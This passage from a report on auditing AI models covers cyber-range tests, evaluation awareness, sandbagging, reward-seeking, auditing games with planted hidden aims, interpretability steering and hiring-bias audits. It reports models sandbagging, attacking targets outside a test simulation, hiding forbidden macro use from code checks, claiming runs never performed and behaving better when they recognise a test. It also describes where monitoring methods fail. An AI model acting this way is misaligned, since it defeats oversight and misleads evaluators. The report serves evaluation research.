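AISI's puzzle attempts cost an average of about $10 each at the 50-million-token limit. At that price, five attempts at each of 70 puzzles would cost $3,500 per model. A government institute can afford that, but the cost adds up if the auditor also wants to compare harnesses. Irregular suggests reporting the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high when the budget is too small for anything to succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when extra tokens only prolong runs that will fail anyway.

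The right token budget depends on what the auditor wants to claim. To track progress over several years, AISI keeps the budget for some tests at 2.5 million tokens, accepting that this understates what the models can do. An auditor who wants to conclude that a model lacks a dangerous capability needs the largest budget a serious attacker might afford, and evidence that the score has stopped rising. AISI did not treat even GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy as proof that the model couldn't succeed. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes AISI's caution that more time, more tokens or different prompts might have changed the result.

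### Studies of people using a model

In all these tests the model works alone, so measuring uplift requires a study of people using it. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes a study of 62 volunteers at Meta, half of them experts in attacking systems and half technical staff from other fields. Each spent an hour on a hacking challenge using a search engine, then an hour on a different challenge using both the search engine and Llama 3 405B. The researchers recorded which phases of the attack each person completed and how long each phase took.

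That model is long out of date, but the study's design is still instructive. Everyone worked without the model first, so practice could have improved their second-hour results and tiredness could have worsened them. The two challenges may also have differed in difficulty. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a later study of defenders, 58 people tried to identify phishing emails or network intrusions. With a model's help, they raised fewer false alarms about emails and missed fewer intrusions. They also showed a learning effect when they later worked alone, so order can matter. Random assignment to separate groups, as in Active Site's biology trial, avoids order effects but needs more participants.

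Human studies matter less for attacks that a model can carry out from start to finish, because a novice who only has to state the goal will succeed about as often as the model does alone. These studies remain important for harder targets, where an expert might steer the model past the point at which it gets stuck. AISI did not measure whether an expert could do this for Zero Energy.

### What the ranges leave out

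Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no security team watched the network or responded to the attack. AISI had said in the spring that it wanted ranges with real-time incident response, but its hardest published range still lacked it. Defenders would make the test more realistic and also change a model's chance of finishing. In the earlier example, a model with an 80% chance of success at each step finished 77% of runs because it had three tries at each step. If a failed try alerted someone who then cut off its access, the model would have only one try per step and would almost never finish. Existing ranges do not penalise a model for setting off alarms, so a good score may reflect repeated attempts that a well-staffed company would notice.

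Other omissions make the range easier or harder to attack than a real company's network. According to Zorz, some Windows security features were off because they did not work well in the simulation, the software lacked recent updates, and there were no cloud services, real users or ageing systems. The models also had no internet access. A real network is easier to get lost in, but it also has more forgotten machines and careless employees to exploit.

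A setup error by AISI also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended. They still had no passwords, but Thesis9 reports that AISI considers their starting point equivalent to that of an attacker who already has a foothold. The result is therefore better evidence that the models can take over a network from inside than that they can break into one. AISI plans to test the two separately. It also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the success rate does not apply to the public product.

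### Flaws and break-ins outside the tests

Finding flaws in real software is the best confirmation that these scores reflect real capability, because the people who maintain the software can reproduce the flaws. GPT-6 Astra found several unreported flaws during Irregular's tests, including one in the latest version of a widely used database, and two more during OpenAI's own test. One of the flaws found in Irregular's tests was in a common browser, but the testers had switched off a protective layer, so the flaw alone would not have compromised an ordinary user's browser.

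Actual attacks show that some models can succeed outside a simulation. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists an espionage campaign that AI conducted almost entirely, which Anthropic reported in autumn 2025, and reported attacks in August 2026 on government organisations in an Asian country. Booz Allen sells cyber defence, so it benefits if the threat looks serious. More importantly, a list of successful attacks doesn't show how many attempts failed, so nobody can use it to calculate a success rate to compare with AISI's 12 out of 12. The incidents also can't show whether a range overstates a model's chances against a particular company.

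### Thresholds for a capability with two uses

A test of how well a model finds security flaws doesn't measure whether its users will fix those flaws or exploit them. Defenders use the same skills as attackers. Companies hire people to attack their own networks, and programmers write exploits to prove that a flaw is worth fixing. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI's staff spent two weeks using models to look for mistakes in the setup of their own cloud systems, and found some.

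This makes it hard to say what score is dangerous. Suppose 5% of attacks on a type of company succeed, and a model would double that to 10%. If defenders use the same model to find and fix the flaws that 60% of the successful attacks depend on, the rate falls to 4%, lower than before the model existed. Companies that fix nothing still face 10%. The 60% depends on who gets the model first and how quickly companies install updates, and no test of the model can measure either.

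OpenAI avoids the question by defining the top level in its policy, "Critical", by capability alone. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws and build working exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at this level in September 2026, partly because the model had broken through a hardened browser and a hardened operating system in expert-led tests. AISI thinks its own Zero Energy results support the rating. But Irregular, which tested the model with OpenAI's cooperation, concluded that the capabilities it observed did not extend to fully hardened targets.

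These conclusions may all be correct, because the testers used different targets and "hardened" has no agreed meaning. A cyber range with some protections turned off and nobody monitoring it might or might not count as hardened. An auditor could check the rating only if the company specified beforehand which products count, how they are configured, how many the model must defeat, and with what budget.

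The threshold can also hinder defenders. OpenAI initially restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and expected its safeguards to interfere with legitimate security work more than it would like. A lower threshold would restrict more models and slow down repairs, while a higher one would give attackers more capable tools. Delays matter because defenders' lead over attackers is temporary. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards, were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones on its cyber tests. Defenders who wait three months for access could lose about half of that lead.

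## Finding hidden aims and deliberate underperformance

The biology and cyber tests above assume that the model tried its best. A model that sandbags, or deliberately does badly on a test, would look safer than it is. Tests of conduct have a similar weakness, because a model that can tell when it is being tested (evaluation awareness) may behave well only then. Both problems become more serious if training has given the model an aim that its developer did not intend.

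Sandbagging already occurs in some tests. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes GPT-5 sandbagging to avoid losing capabilities, so it could better pursue a long-term goal. Nobody had planted this behaviour, although the goals Apollo Research's testers wrote into the instructions strongly influenced how deceptive the model was.

### How often models recognise a test

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They asked 12 models up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether its purpose was to accomplish a practical task or to measure the model. Each transcript's score was the share of "test" answers. The AUROC for separating tests from real use, where 0.5 is chance, ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model in each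 of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families scored highest within its family, so later models may do better still.

Part of this score reflects which model wrote the responses in the transcripts. All the judging models, including those from other companies, generally found conversations with Claude more like real use. The models also considered whether a transcript was a test only because the researchers asked them. A model that can identify tests when asked may never consider the question unprompted, and it could lie about what it had noticed.

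Testers therefore also look for unprompted remarks in a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives rates from Apollo's tests of strategic deception and sabotage. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also counts awareness that appears only in the model's internal activity.

| Model | What testers counted | Rate | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
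| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Runs of Apollo's scheming tests with reasoning about evaluation | Up to a third | Li and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Spoken awareness, early and late in training | 20%, then 80% | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | Samples with spoken awareness, at very high reasoning effort | 27.7% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same | 41.1% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same, at maximum effort | 50.6% | OpenAI |
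| Claude Mythos Preview | Turns in behavioural tests with spoken or unspoken awareness | 7.6%, with another 9.4% unclear | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Turns in Anthropic's own coding work | About 0.3% | Anthropic |

The figures for Mythos Preview look low partly because they count single turns, while Apollo counted whole samples. It is more informative to compare Mythos Preview's behavior in tests and in real work, since signs of awareness were about 25 times as common in tests. But the real work was mostly less dramatic than the tests, and Anthropic acknowledges that the model might wrongly suspect a test more often in high-stakes real tasks.

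The problem has persisted in later Claude models. Anthropic found significantly more verbalised awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models, though with only modest effects on behaviour so far. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had significant awareness and did not always put it into words.

A simple calculation shows how much this could distort a result. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises a share *a* of them. If testers observe misbehaviour at a rate *r*, the rate among unrecognised tests is

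*r* / (1 − *a*).

If *a* is Astra's 41.1%, the true rate would be 1.7 times the observed one, and most safety arguments could still hold. If unspoken awareness brought *a* up to 95%, the true rate would be 20 times the observed one. Nobody knows the right value of *a*, and Apollo, which also had only three days for testing, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw in Astra were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

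Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI describes tests in which AISI gave Astra difficult hacking challenges inside a simulation. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 attempts, for instance by trying to insert malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that it is in a simulation, the 60 attacks are weaker evidence of what it would do in reality. But models from other developers had wrongly declared parts of their environment simulated before real security incidents, so this explanation is not very reassuring.

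### Aims acquired in training

Much of a modern model's further training is reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader rewards some behaviours and not others. The model may learn to do what the developer wants or whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, both produce the same behaviour, so an auditor cannot tell them apart by watching the model.

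Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, fine-tuned two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

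A model should break the promise more often in the second copy if it follows its leadership, and more often in the first if it follows the grader. The researchers tested this on checkpoints from the training of OpenAI's o3, with about 300 attempts for each result.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken when the grader rewards completion | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
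| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. Across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader on style, such as which quotation marks to use, also rose on average during training, though the amount varied by test. How it weighed other parties, such as users and developers, against each other changed comparatively little, so the later models had not simply become more responsive to everything in the documents.

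These checkpoints came from a training run focused on capabilities, without safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. But they matter for any audit of a model's behavior, because an alignment test is also a kind of grader. A model that aims for whatever graders reward would do well on the test but might behave differently when nobody is scoring it. Training the model to correct a bad result might then teach it only what that particular test rewards.

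Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs through training because stating the grader's preference in the prompt can reveal that the model is being tested. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated an open conflict between the grader's and the user's preferences as a test and wrote its code the way the user preferred.

### The auditing game

It is hard to measure how well auditors find hidden aims in real models, because there is no known answer to check their findings against. Researchers therefore run auditing games, in which a red team trains a model with a secret flaw and a blue team tries to find it.

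In a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the planted aim was to get high scores from the reward models that grade a language model's answers during training, even by exploiting the reward models' mistakes. The researchers also trained the model to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four blue teams found it. Those three had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only converse with the model. The successful teams' techniques included searching the training data, getting the model to respond outside its usual role as an assistant, and using sparse autoencoders, which are programs that break a model's internal activity into thousands of "features", each of which tends to respond to one recognisable subject.

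The result is consistent with the argument for deeper access, but one losing team is weak evidence. The game also included no models without hidden aims, so it could not measure how often auditors would report a hidden aim that wasn't there.

### Two sandbaggers among five models

AISI's auditing games added models that were not deliberately underperforming. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a blue team of three or four people five models and their scores on several capability tests. Two of the models underperformed unless the prompt contained a "password", which let the red team prove that they still had the ability. One, Cedar, imitated the answers of a much smaller model on many kinds of task. The other, Oak, did badly only on hacking puzzles, and its password was a description of the available tools indented by two spaces instead of the usual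 four.

The red team gave two of the three innocent models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages mid-argument. The third was an otherwise unmodified small model that the red team had padded with useless layers to make it look bigger.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours but could not train the models. It classified one of the five correctly, fewer than the two or three expected from random guessing. It suspected all three innocent models and wrote that Cedar, one of the two guilty ones, was the only model anyone should deploy. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. It caught Cedar and cleared one innocent model but became less suspicious of Oak, the other guilty model, so it classified two of the five correctly.

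| Method | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Reading transcripts, with AI tools to help | Found nothing suspicious in Cedar; raised many false alarms about innocent models |
| Trying different prompts and looking for a jump in scores | Raised Oak's score by 8 points on the hacking puzzles, but innocent models improved as much on other tasks |
| Probes that look for deception in internal activity | Pointed to Cedar on many tasks, but double negatives also set them off, and the team did not trust them |
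| Fine-tuning on one correct answer to the test | Exposed Cedar; would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points, but the team ran out of time |
| Fine-tuning the model not to refuse | Did not improve the sandbaggers' scores |
| Sparse autoencoders, tried after the game | Found some suspicious features, but it is unclear whether they would have changed the verdict |

The game had only a few models and one blue team, so it cannot provide a detection rate for each method. Its clearest finding is that removing sandbagging was easier than detecting it. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer restored the full ability of both sandbagging models. It also raised the scores of some models that were not sandbagging by around 10 points on certain tests, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. An auditor who only wants to know what a model can do does not need that proof and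 can use the higher score. But the auditor needs a correct answer to train on and permission to fine-tune the model. Training on a different task did not reliably help with Oak's narrow sandbagging.

Most current checks are much less thorough. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had a grader model read 800 transcripts from biological, chemical and cyber tests, and it rated none above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. If the grader recognised every case, the sandbagging rate would be below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But the grader may miss cases, as the blue team did when it read Cedar's transcripts closely and found nothing wrong. The check is better evidence against clumsy sandbagging than against a skilful imitation of a weaker model.

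### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Auditing games with human teams are expensive, and nobody can play the same one twice. AuditBench replaces the blue team with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, and gives it 56 models to examine. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

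The investigator could always chat with the model. The researchers added one tool at a time and ran each combination 16 times per model. A run succeeded if any of the investigator's ten final guesses described the hidden behaviour.

| Added tool | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the model continues many raw passages, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling: the model writes the user's messages instead of its own | 53.2% |
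| Prefilling: the model must continue replies that someone else has begun | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals, although many commercial chat interfaces do not offer them. They worked well only when a second AI model wrote a large and varied set of prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, all three did about as well as just chatting with the model.

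User sampling, in which a model writes the user's side of a conversation, can reveal behaviour that direct questions miss. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Under user sampling, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, the investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs against the models with weaker training, while none of the white-box tools helped.

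Some tools hindered the investigator. For example, models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, which created false leads. The 58% success rate also overstates likely performance in practice, because the investigator is allowed ten guesses and every model tested has a hidden fault. Few people would believe an auditor who made ten accusations against a real product if nine were wrong.

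### Reading and altering internal activity

Interpretability research tries to work out what a model's internal activity represents. This could show an auditor whether a false statement was a mistake or a deliberate invention, which the text alone often cannot. One common technique, applied here to the sense of being tested, has four steps:

1. Write pairs of prompts that describe similar situations, except that in one of each pair an agent recognises a test. Record the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers *h*, on both.
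2. Average each kind and subtract one from the other: *v* = mean(*h* with test) − mean(*h* without test). The result is a direction that roughly represents "this is a test".
3. To read the model, measure how far its activity on a new conversation points along *v*.
4. To alter the model, subtract a little of *v* as it runs, so that *h* becomes *h* − α*v*, and see whether its behaviour changes.

A related way to read the recordings is to train a simple classifier on them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that such a classifier could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models tested, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. This shows that the information is present in the models, but not that they use it. The classifier might be responding to differences in style between the two sets of prompts.

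Anthropic also trains models that translate a model's internal activity into sentences. In one case Anthropic describes, Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros, a kind of small script. It used them anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The model did not mention a grader in its written reasoning, but the translation described the variable as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". In another, an early copy of Mythos 5.1 told a user that one strategy for a computer game had won "in my runs", though it had run nothing. The translation of its activity at that point included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session".

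Such translations can suggest where to look, but another model produces them and they may be wrong. For Mythos Preview, the translations agreed only weakly with a probe built from a direction like *v*. Anthropic did not test whether the hidden thoughts about a grader caused the behaviour.

The fourth step does test for a cause. In an early version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic suppressed three directions connected with being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when observed. For comparison, it also suppressed random directions drawn from sentences about subjects such as trains. Suppressing the three directions made the model less likely to mention being tested and made it behave somewhat worse. The largest increase in misbehaviour was in helping with harmful requests, while deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even then, the model misbehaved less than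 Claude Opus 4.6 did without suppression.

Some of this model's good behaviour under test therefore depended on its awareness of being tested, though apparently not most of it. The true effect may be larger, because Anthropic suppressed this awareness about as strongly as it could without garbling the model's output, and some may have remained. An auditor could report the results with and without suppression as a range.

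Interpretability helped less in AuditBench. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three to four points on models trained more strongly not to confess. With sparse autoencoders, the investigator found one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 by chatting alone, but two black-box tools revealed it in 15. In other cases the investigator saw the right feature but did not understand its significance. A more capable investigator might make better use of the same evidence.

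### Planted flaws and natural ones

In all these games, the flaws that researchers plant may be easier to find than flaws that develop during ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity, whereas a natural aim might be more diffuse. Their results support this concern. With the same 14 behaviours, average success across the tools ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% depending only on how the researchers had trained the models. Nobody knows which training method, if any, resembles the way a real flaw would arise, so these percentages can't serve as estimates of the chance that an audit would catch one.

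Planted flaws can also be harder to find than flaws that arise on their own. AISI's red team trained Cedar and Oak to underperform directly, so neither had to plan it. A model that decided to sandbag for its own reasons might reveal this in its written reasoning. But Taylor and colleagues warn that their most successful method, fine-tuning on one answer, may work less well on such a model, because it may unlock a password-protected ability more easily than it overcomes a goal.

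Researchers defend planted flaws mainly by arguing that they need a known answer to score a method. Once a method works on planted flaws, they can try it on ordinary models, as Højmark and colleagues did. They first checked their measure on models with known aims. They also measured an average shift towards the grader of 86 points in a model that others had trained to cheat on tests, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. Nobody had planted the reward-seeking they found in o3's checkpoints. This makes it hard to dismiss hidden aims as an artefact of the games, but it does not show how many natural flaws the same methods miss.

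An auditor could use planted flaws as a control in a real audit. The blue team would receive the company's model along with several others, some with planted flaws and some without, and the same hours and tools for each. If the team missed the planted flaws or reported flaws in the clean models, readers would have good reason to discount its verdict on the company's model.

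## Testing for discrimination and false information

A model's ordinary answers can contain discrimination or false information even if the model has no hidden aim. Auditors usually test for discrimination by sending the model two requests that differ in one detail, such as an applicant's name. They test for false information by comparing the model's answers with verified facts.

### Paired tests

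Economists developed the paired test to study human employers. In a 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, some under names common among White Americans and others under names common among Black Americans. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that employers called back about 6.5% of the applicants with Black names and 9.7% of those with White names.

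An auditor can test a language model for discrimination by changing a name, a dialect or a stated group in a prompt and leaving everything else the same. Any consistent difference in the answers must come from that change. But names suggest income and class as well as race, so a test that changes the name measures the model's response to everything the name conveys.

Two measures summarise the result. The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' selection rates. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 30% of women and 45% of men, the gap is 15 percentage points and the impact ratio for women is 0.30/0.45 ≈ 0.67. US regulators usually treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, though this "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not the legal standard.

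The callback rates in the 2004 experiment also give a ratio of 0.67, although the gap was only about 3 percentage points. The ratio can look reassuring when most people succeed. A tool that accepts 90% of men and 75% of women passes with a ratio of 0.83, but it rejects women two and a half times as often as men.

Both measures are averages, so an auditor should also count the pairs in which the answer changed. Gao and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for a yes-or-no decision on 24,024 pairs of applications. It accepted only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, so the gap was (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. If names made no difference, the 1,396 disagreements would split about evenly, and a split this uneven would almost never occur by chance. With only 500 pairs, an auditor would expect about 29 disagreements, split roughly 20 to 9, which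 would not be statistically significant.

Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names by 3.01 points, but it gave different answers within 15% of pairs. Most of these differences cancelled out in the average. Some may have been random, because a model can give different answers to the same request. Auditors need to repeat identical requests to measure this noise.

Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) show in *AgentFairBench* that the highest and lowest of six random scores are on average 2.25 times as far apart as two random scores. An auditor who compares the spread across six demographic groups with the difference between two repeat runs will therefore see bias where there is none. The researchers made this mistake in an early draft of their paper.

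### Hiring studies that disagree

Recent studies of language models in hiring have tested different kinds of judgement. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening via language model retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) ranked résumés by their similarity to a job description. An and colleagues asked for a score out of 100 in an experiment they summarise in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) asked whether to interview each candidate. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) asked for ratings, decisions and rankings, while *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) asked for a salary estimate, suitable jobs and a short recommendation.

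| Study | Models | Size | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wilson and Caliskan | Three models that turn text into numbers for searching | 554 résumés, 571 job descriptions | White names favoured in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%; men's names in 51.9% and women's in 11.1% |
| VoxDev | Five, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 361,000 résumés | Women scored higher in all five and Black men lower in most; for GPT-3.5, by about 0.45 and 0.30 points out of 100 |
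| Karvonen and Marks | Several, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet | 111 résumés in one of two test sets | Black and female candidates favoured by up to 12 points once the prompt included realistic details |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023 | 24,024 pairs for race, 48,048 for gender | White names favoured by 2.12 points, men by 1.92 |
| Gao and colleagues | 13 later models (12 for gender) | The same for each model | Either no clear gap, or Black names favoured by up to 3.01 points and women by up to 5.80 |
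| Vohra and Ravikiran | Five, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 | 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage | None of 36 planned comparisons significant after correction for multiple tests |
| Keita and colleagues | Five, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini | 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions | Salary estimates 0.98% to 2.82% higher for men; race differences less consistent |

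Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias has reversed since 2023, probably because developers trained later models to avoid discrimination. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, suggest the same cause for the slight preference they found for women and non-White candidates. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it by varying how models were trained, and Gao and colleagues included only one model from 2023.

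The results for gender don't fit a simple reversal either. GPT-3.5 gave women higher scores in An and colleagues' experiment, but favoured men when Gao and colleagues asked it for a yes-or-no answer and when Keita and colleagues asked it for a salary. The studies may have used different versions of the model, but the kind of judgement probably matters too. An audit of scores would therefore be poor evidence about how a model sets pay.

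The result also depends on which details differ between the two applications. In the main experiment by Keita and colleagues, the male and female versions differed in name, title and pronouns, and also in wording, such as "decisive" for a man and "empathetic" for a woman. When they separated these cues on 300 résumés, the male-coded wording raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role they tested, while the name, title and pronouns did so in only four.

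Most of these gaps would pass the four-fifths rule. An and colleagues estimate that GPT-3.5's bias would cut Black men's chances by 1.4 percentage points if employers advanced everyone who scored at least 80, which is about 35% of applicants. A fall from 35% to 33.6% gives a ratio of 0.96, above the rule's threshold of 0.8. But they also estimate that such a bias could affect about 150,000 Black men in the US, even if employers used the tools only for entry-level jobs.

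### Dialect

Some biases appear only when the model has to infer a person's background, so an audit that changes only a person's stated race can miss them. In 2024 Hofmann and colleagues compared how models judged writers of African American English and writers of standard American English. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), models described African Americans relatively favourably when the text named the group, but judged people negatively when only their dialect suggested their race. The contrast was especially strong in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

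Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, retested the idea on Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. They used 2,019 pairs of tweets that expressed the same intent in the two dialects, and had the models rate each tweet from 1 to 5 for twelve traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. All three models rated the African American English tweets less favourably, mostly by small to moderate amounts. The differences generally grew when the models rated both versions together, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3. Naming the dialect often increased the bias, contrary to the earlier finding.

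The size of the effect may be different in a current hiring tool, because these models date from 2024 and the test had them rate tweets, not make hiring decisions. Training Llama to give both versions the same score did not reliably remove the bias, since it narrowed the difference for some traits and widened it for others. One possible source of the bias is the reward models that developers use in training. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that these generally give higher scores to replies in mainstream English, even when the user writes in African American English.

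### How the test changes the answer

An earlier study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for this reversal in hiring, lending and triage and did not find it. A candidate's place in the list affected the ranking about as much as race did. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 positions, so an auditor who always put the White applicant first could mistake this effect for racial bias.

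The models also recognised obvious tests. They ranked all four candidates equally every time when shown one application under four names. When asked what the request was for, they called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties do not prove that the models were hiding a preference. When the researchers disguised the test by mixing applications of different quality, the models said without being asked that it was a fairness test only 2% of the time.

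As a control, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in their data, and their method reliably recovered only the larger ones. With extra data, they could rule out a ranking penalty of more than 0.052 positions for Black applicants in hiring, but their limits for lending and triage were much looser.

Adding realistic details to a prompt can reveal bias that a simple prompt does not. Karvonen and Marks found little bias in four models instructed not to discriminate. They then added a company's name, location and description of its culture, and in some tests told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The models' decisions then showed gaps of up to 12 points, and their written reasoning gave neutral explanations for the biased decisions. A college with mostly Black students was enough to influence the models, so removing names would not have solved the problem. Suppressing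 the directions in the models' internal activity that represented race and gender kept the gaps below 2.5 points.

Evidence on whether a prompt's wording affects results is mixed. Keita and colleagues cite a study in which acceptance rates shifted across 820 versions of a prompt, while Vohra and Ravikiran found no effect from two rewordings. They at first seemed to find a large effect, but the Black and White names in that part of the test had appeared on different applications.

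### Why fairness measures conflict

Paired tests and impact ratios can give different results for the same tool. A tool that penalises career breaks would treat two résumés that differ only in name equally, and so pass a paired test. It might still select far fewer women, because more women take such breaks.

Equal selection rates can also conflict with equal accuracy. Call the share of a group's applicants who are qualified *q*, the share of qualified applicants the tool selects *t*, and the share of unqualified applicants it selects *f*. The group's selection rate is

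*tq* + *f*(1 − *q*).

If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, the gap between their selection rates is

(*t* − *f*)(*q*₁ − *q*₂).

This is zero only if the groups are equally qualified or if *t* = *f*, in which case the tool selects unqualified people at the same rate as qualified ones. Suppose 60% of male applicants and 40% of female applicants are qualified. A tool that made no mistakes would have an impact ratio of 0.67. To select 50% of each group, a tool would have to reject ten qualified men for every hundred male applicants and accept ten unqualified women for every hundred female applicants.

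No algorithm can remove this conflict, so an auditor has to choose a measure and justify it. The example also assumes that someone can say who is qualified. If that judgement comes from past hiring decisions, it may contain the discrimination the auditor is looking for.

### New York City's audit law

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring tools, under Local Law 144, which it has enforced since July 2023. Employers who use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check the tools every year, and must publish a summary of the results. The audit covers race, sex and combinations of the two, but not age or disability.

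According to *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), auditors must report each group's selection rate and impact ratio for a tool that selects applicants. For a tool that scores applicants, they use the share of each group that scores above the median. This can mislead if the employer interviews only the top 5%, because two groups could have the same share above the median but very different shares in the top 5%. The law sets no minimum impact ratio. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* adds that the rules do not specify how the auditor should get access to the tool.

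Few employers published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. The other employers may have been complying with the law, since employers decide for themselves whether their tools play a large enough part in decisions to be covered. An employer with a poor result also has a reason not to publish it, because the fine is at most $1,500 a day, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone sue for far more.

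By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Most reported ratios consistent with the four-fifths rule, but missing data could have changed many of the results. For example, if a tool selects 450 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women, the ratio of their selection rates is 0.89. But suppose another 400 applicants did not state their sex, and the tool selected 100 of them. If all 100 were men and the 300 it rejected were women, the true ratio would be 0.62. The published figures would not be enough to rule out this worst case.

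In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city's handling of complaints. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's team found 17 possible violations among 32 companies, where the city had found one. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* notes that the city agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

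New York's experience is weak evidence about whether mandatory bias audits reduce discrimination, because few employers demonstrably complied and the city rarely checked. It more strongly supports writing laws so that companies cannot decide for themselves whether they are covered.

### AI answers about news

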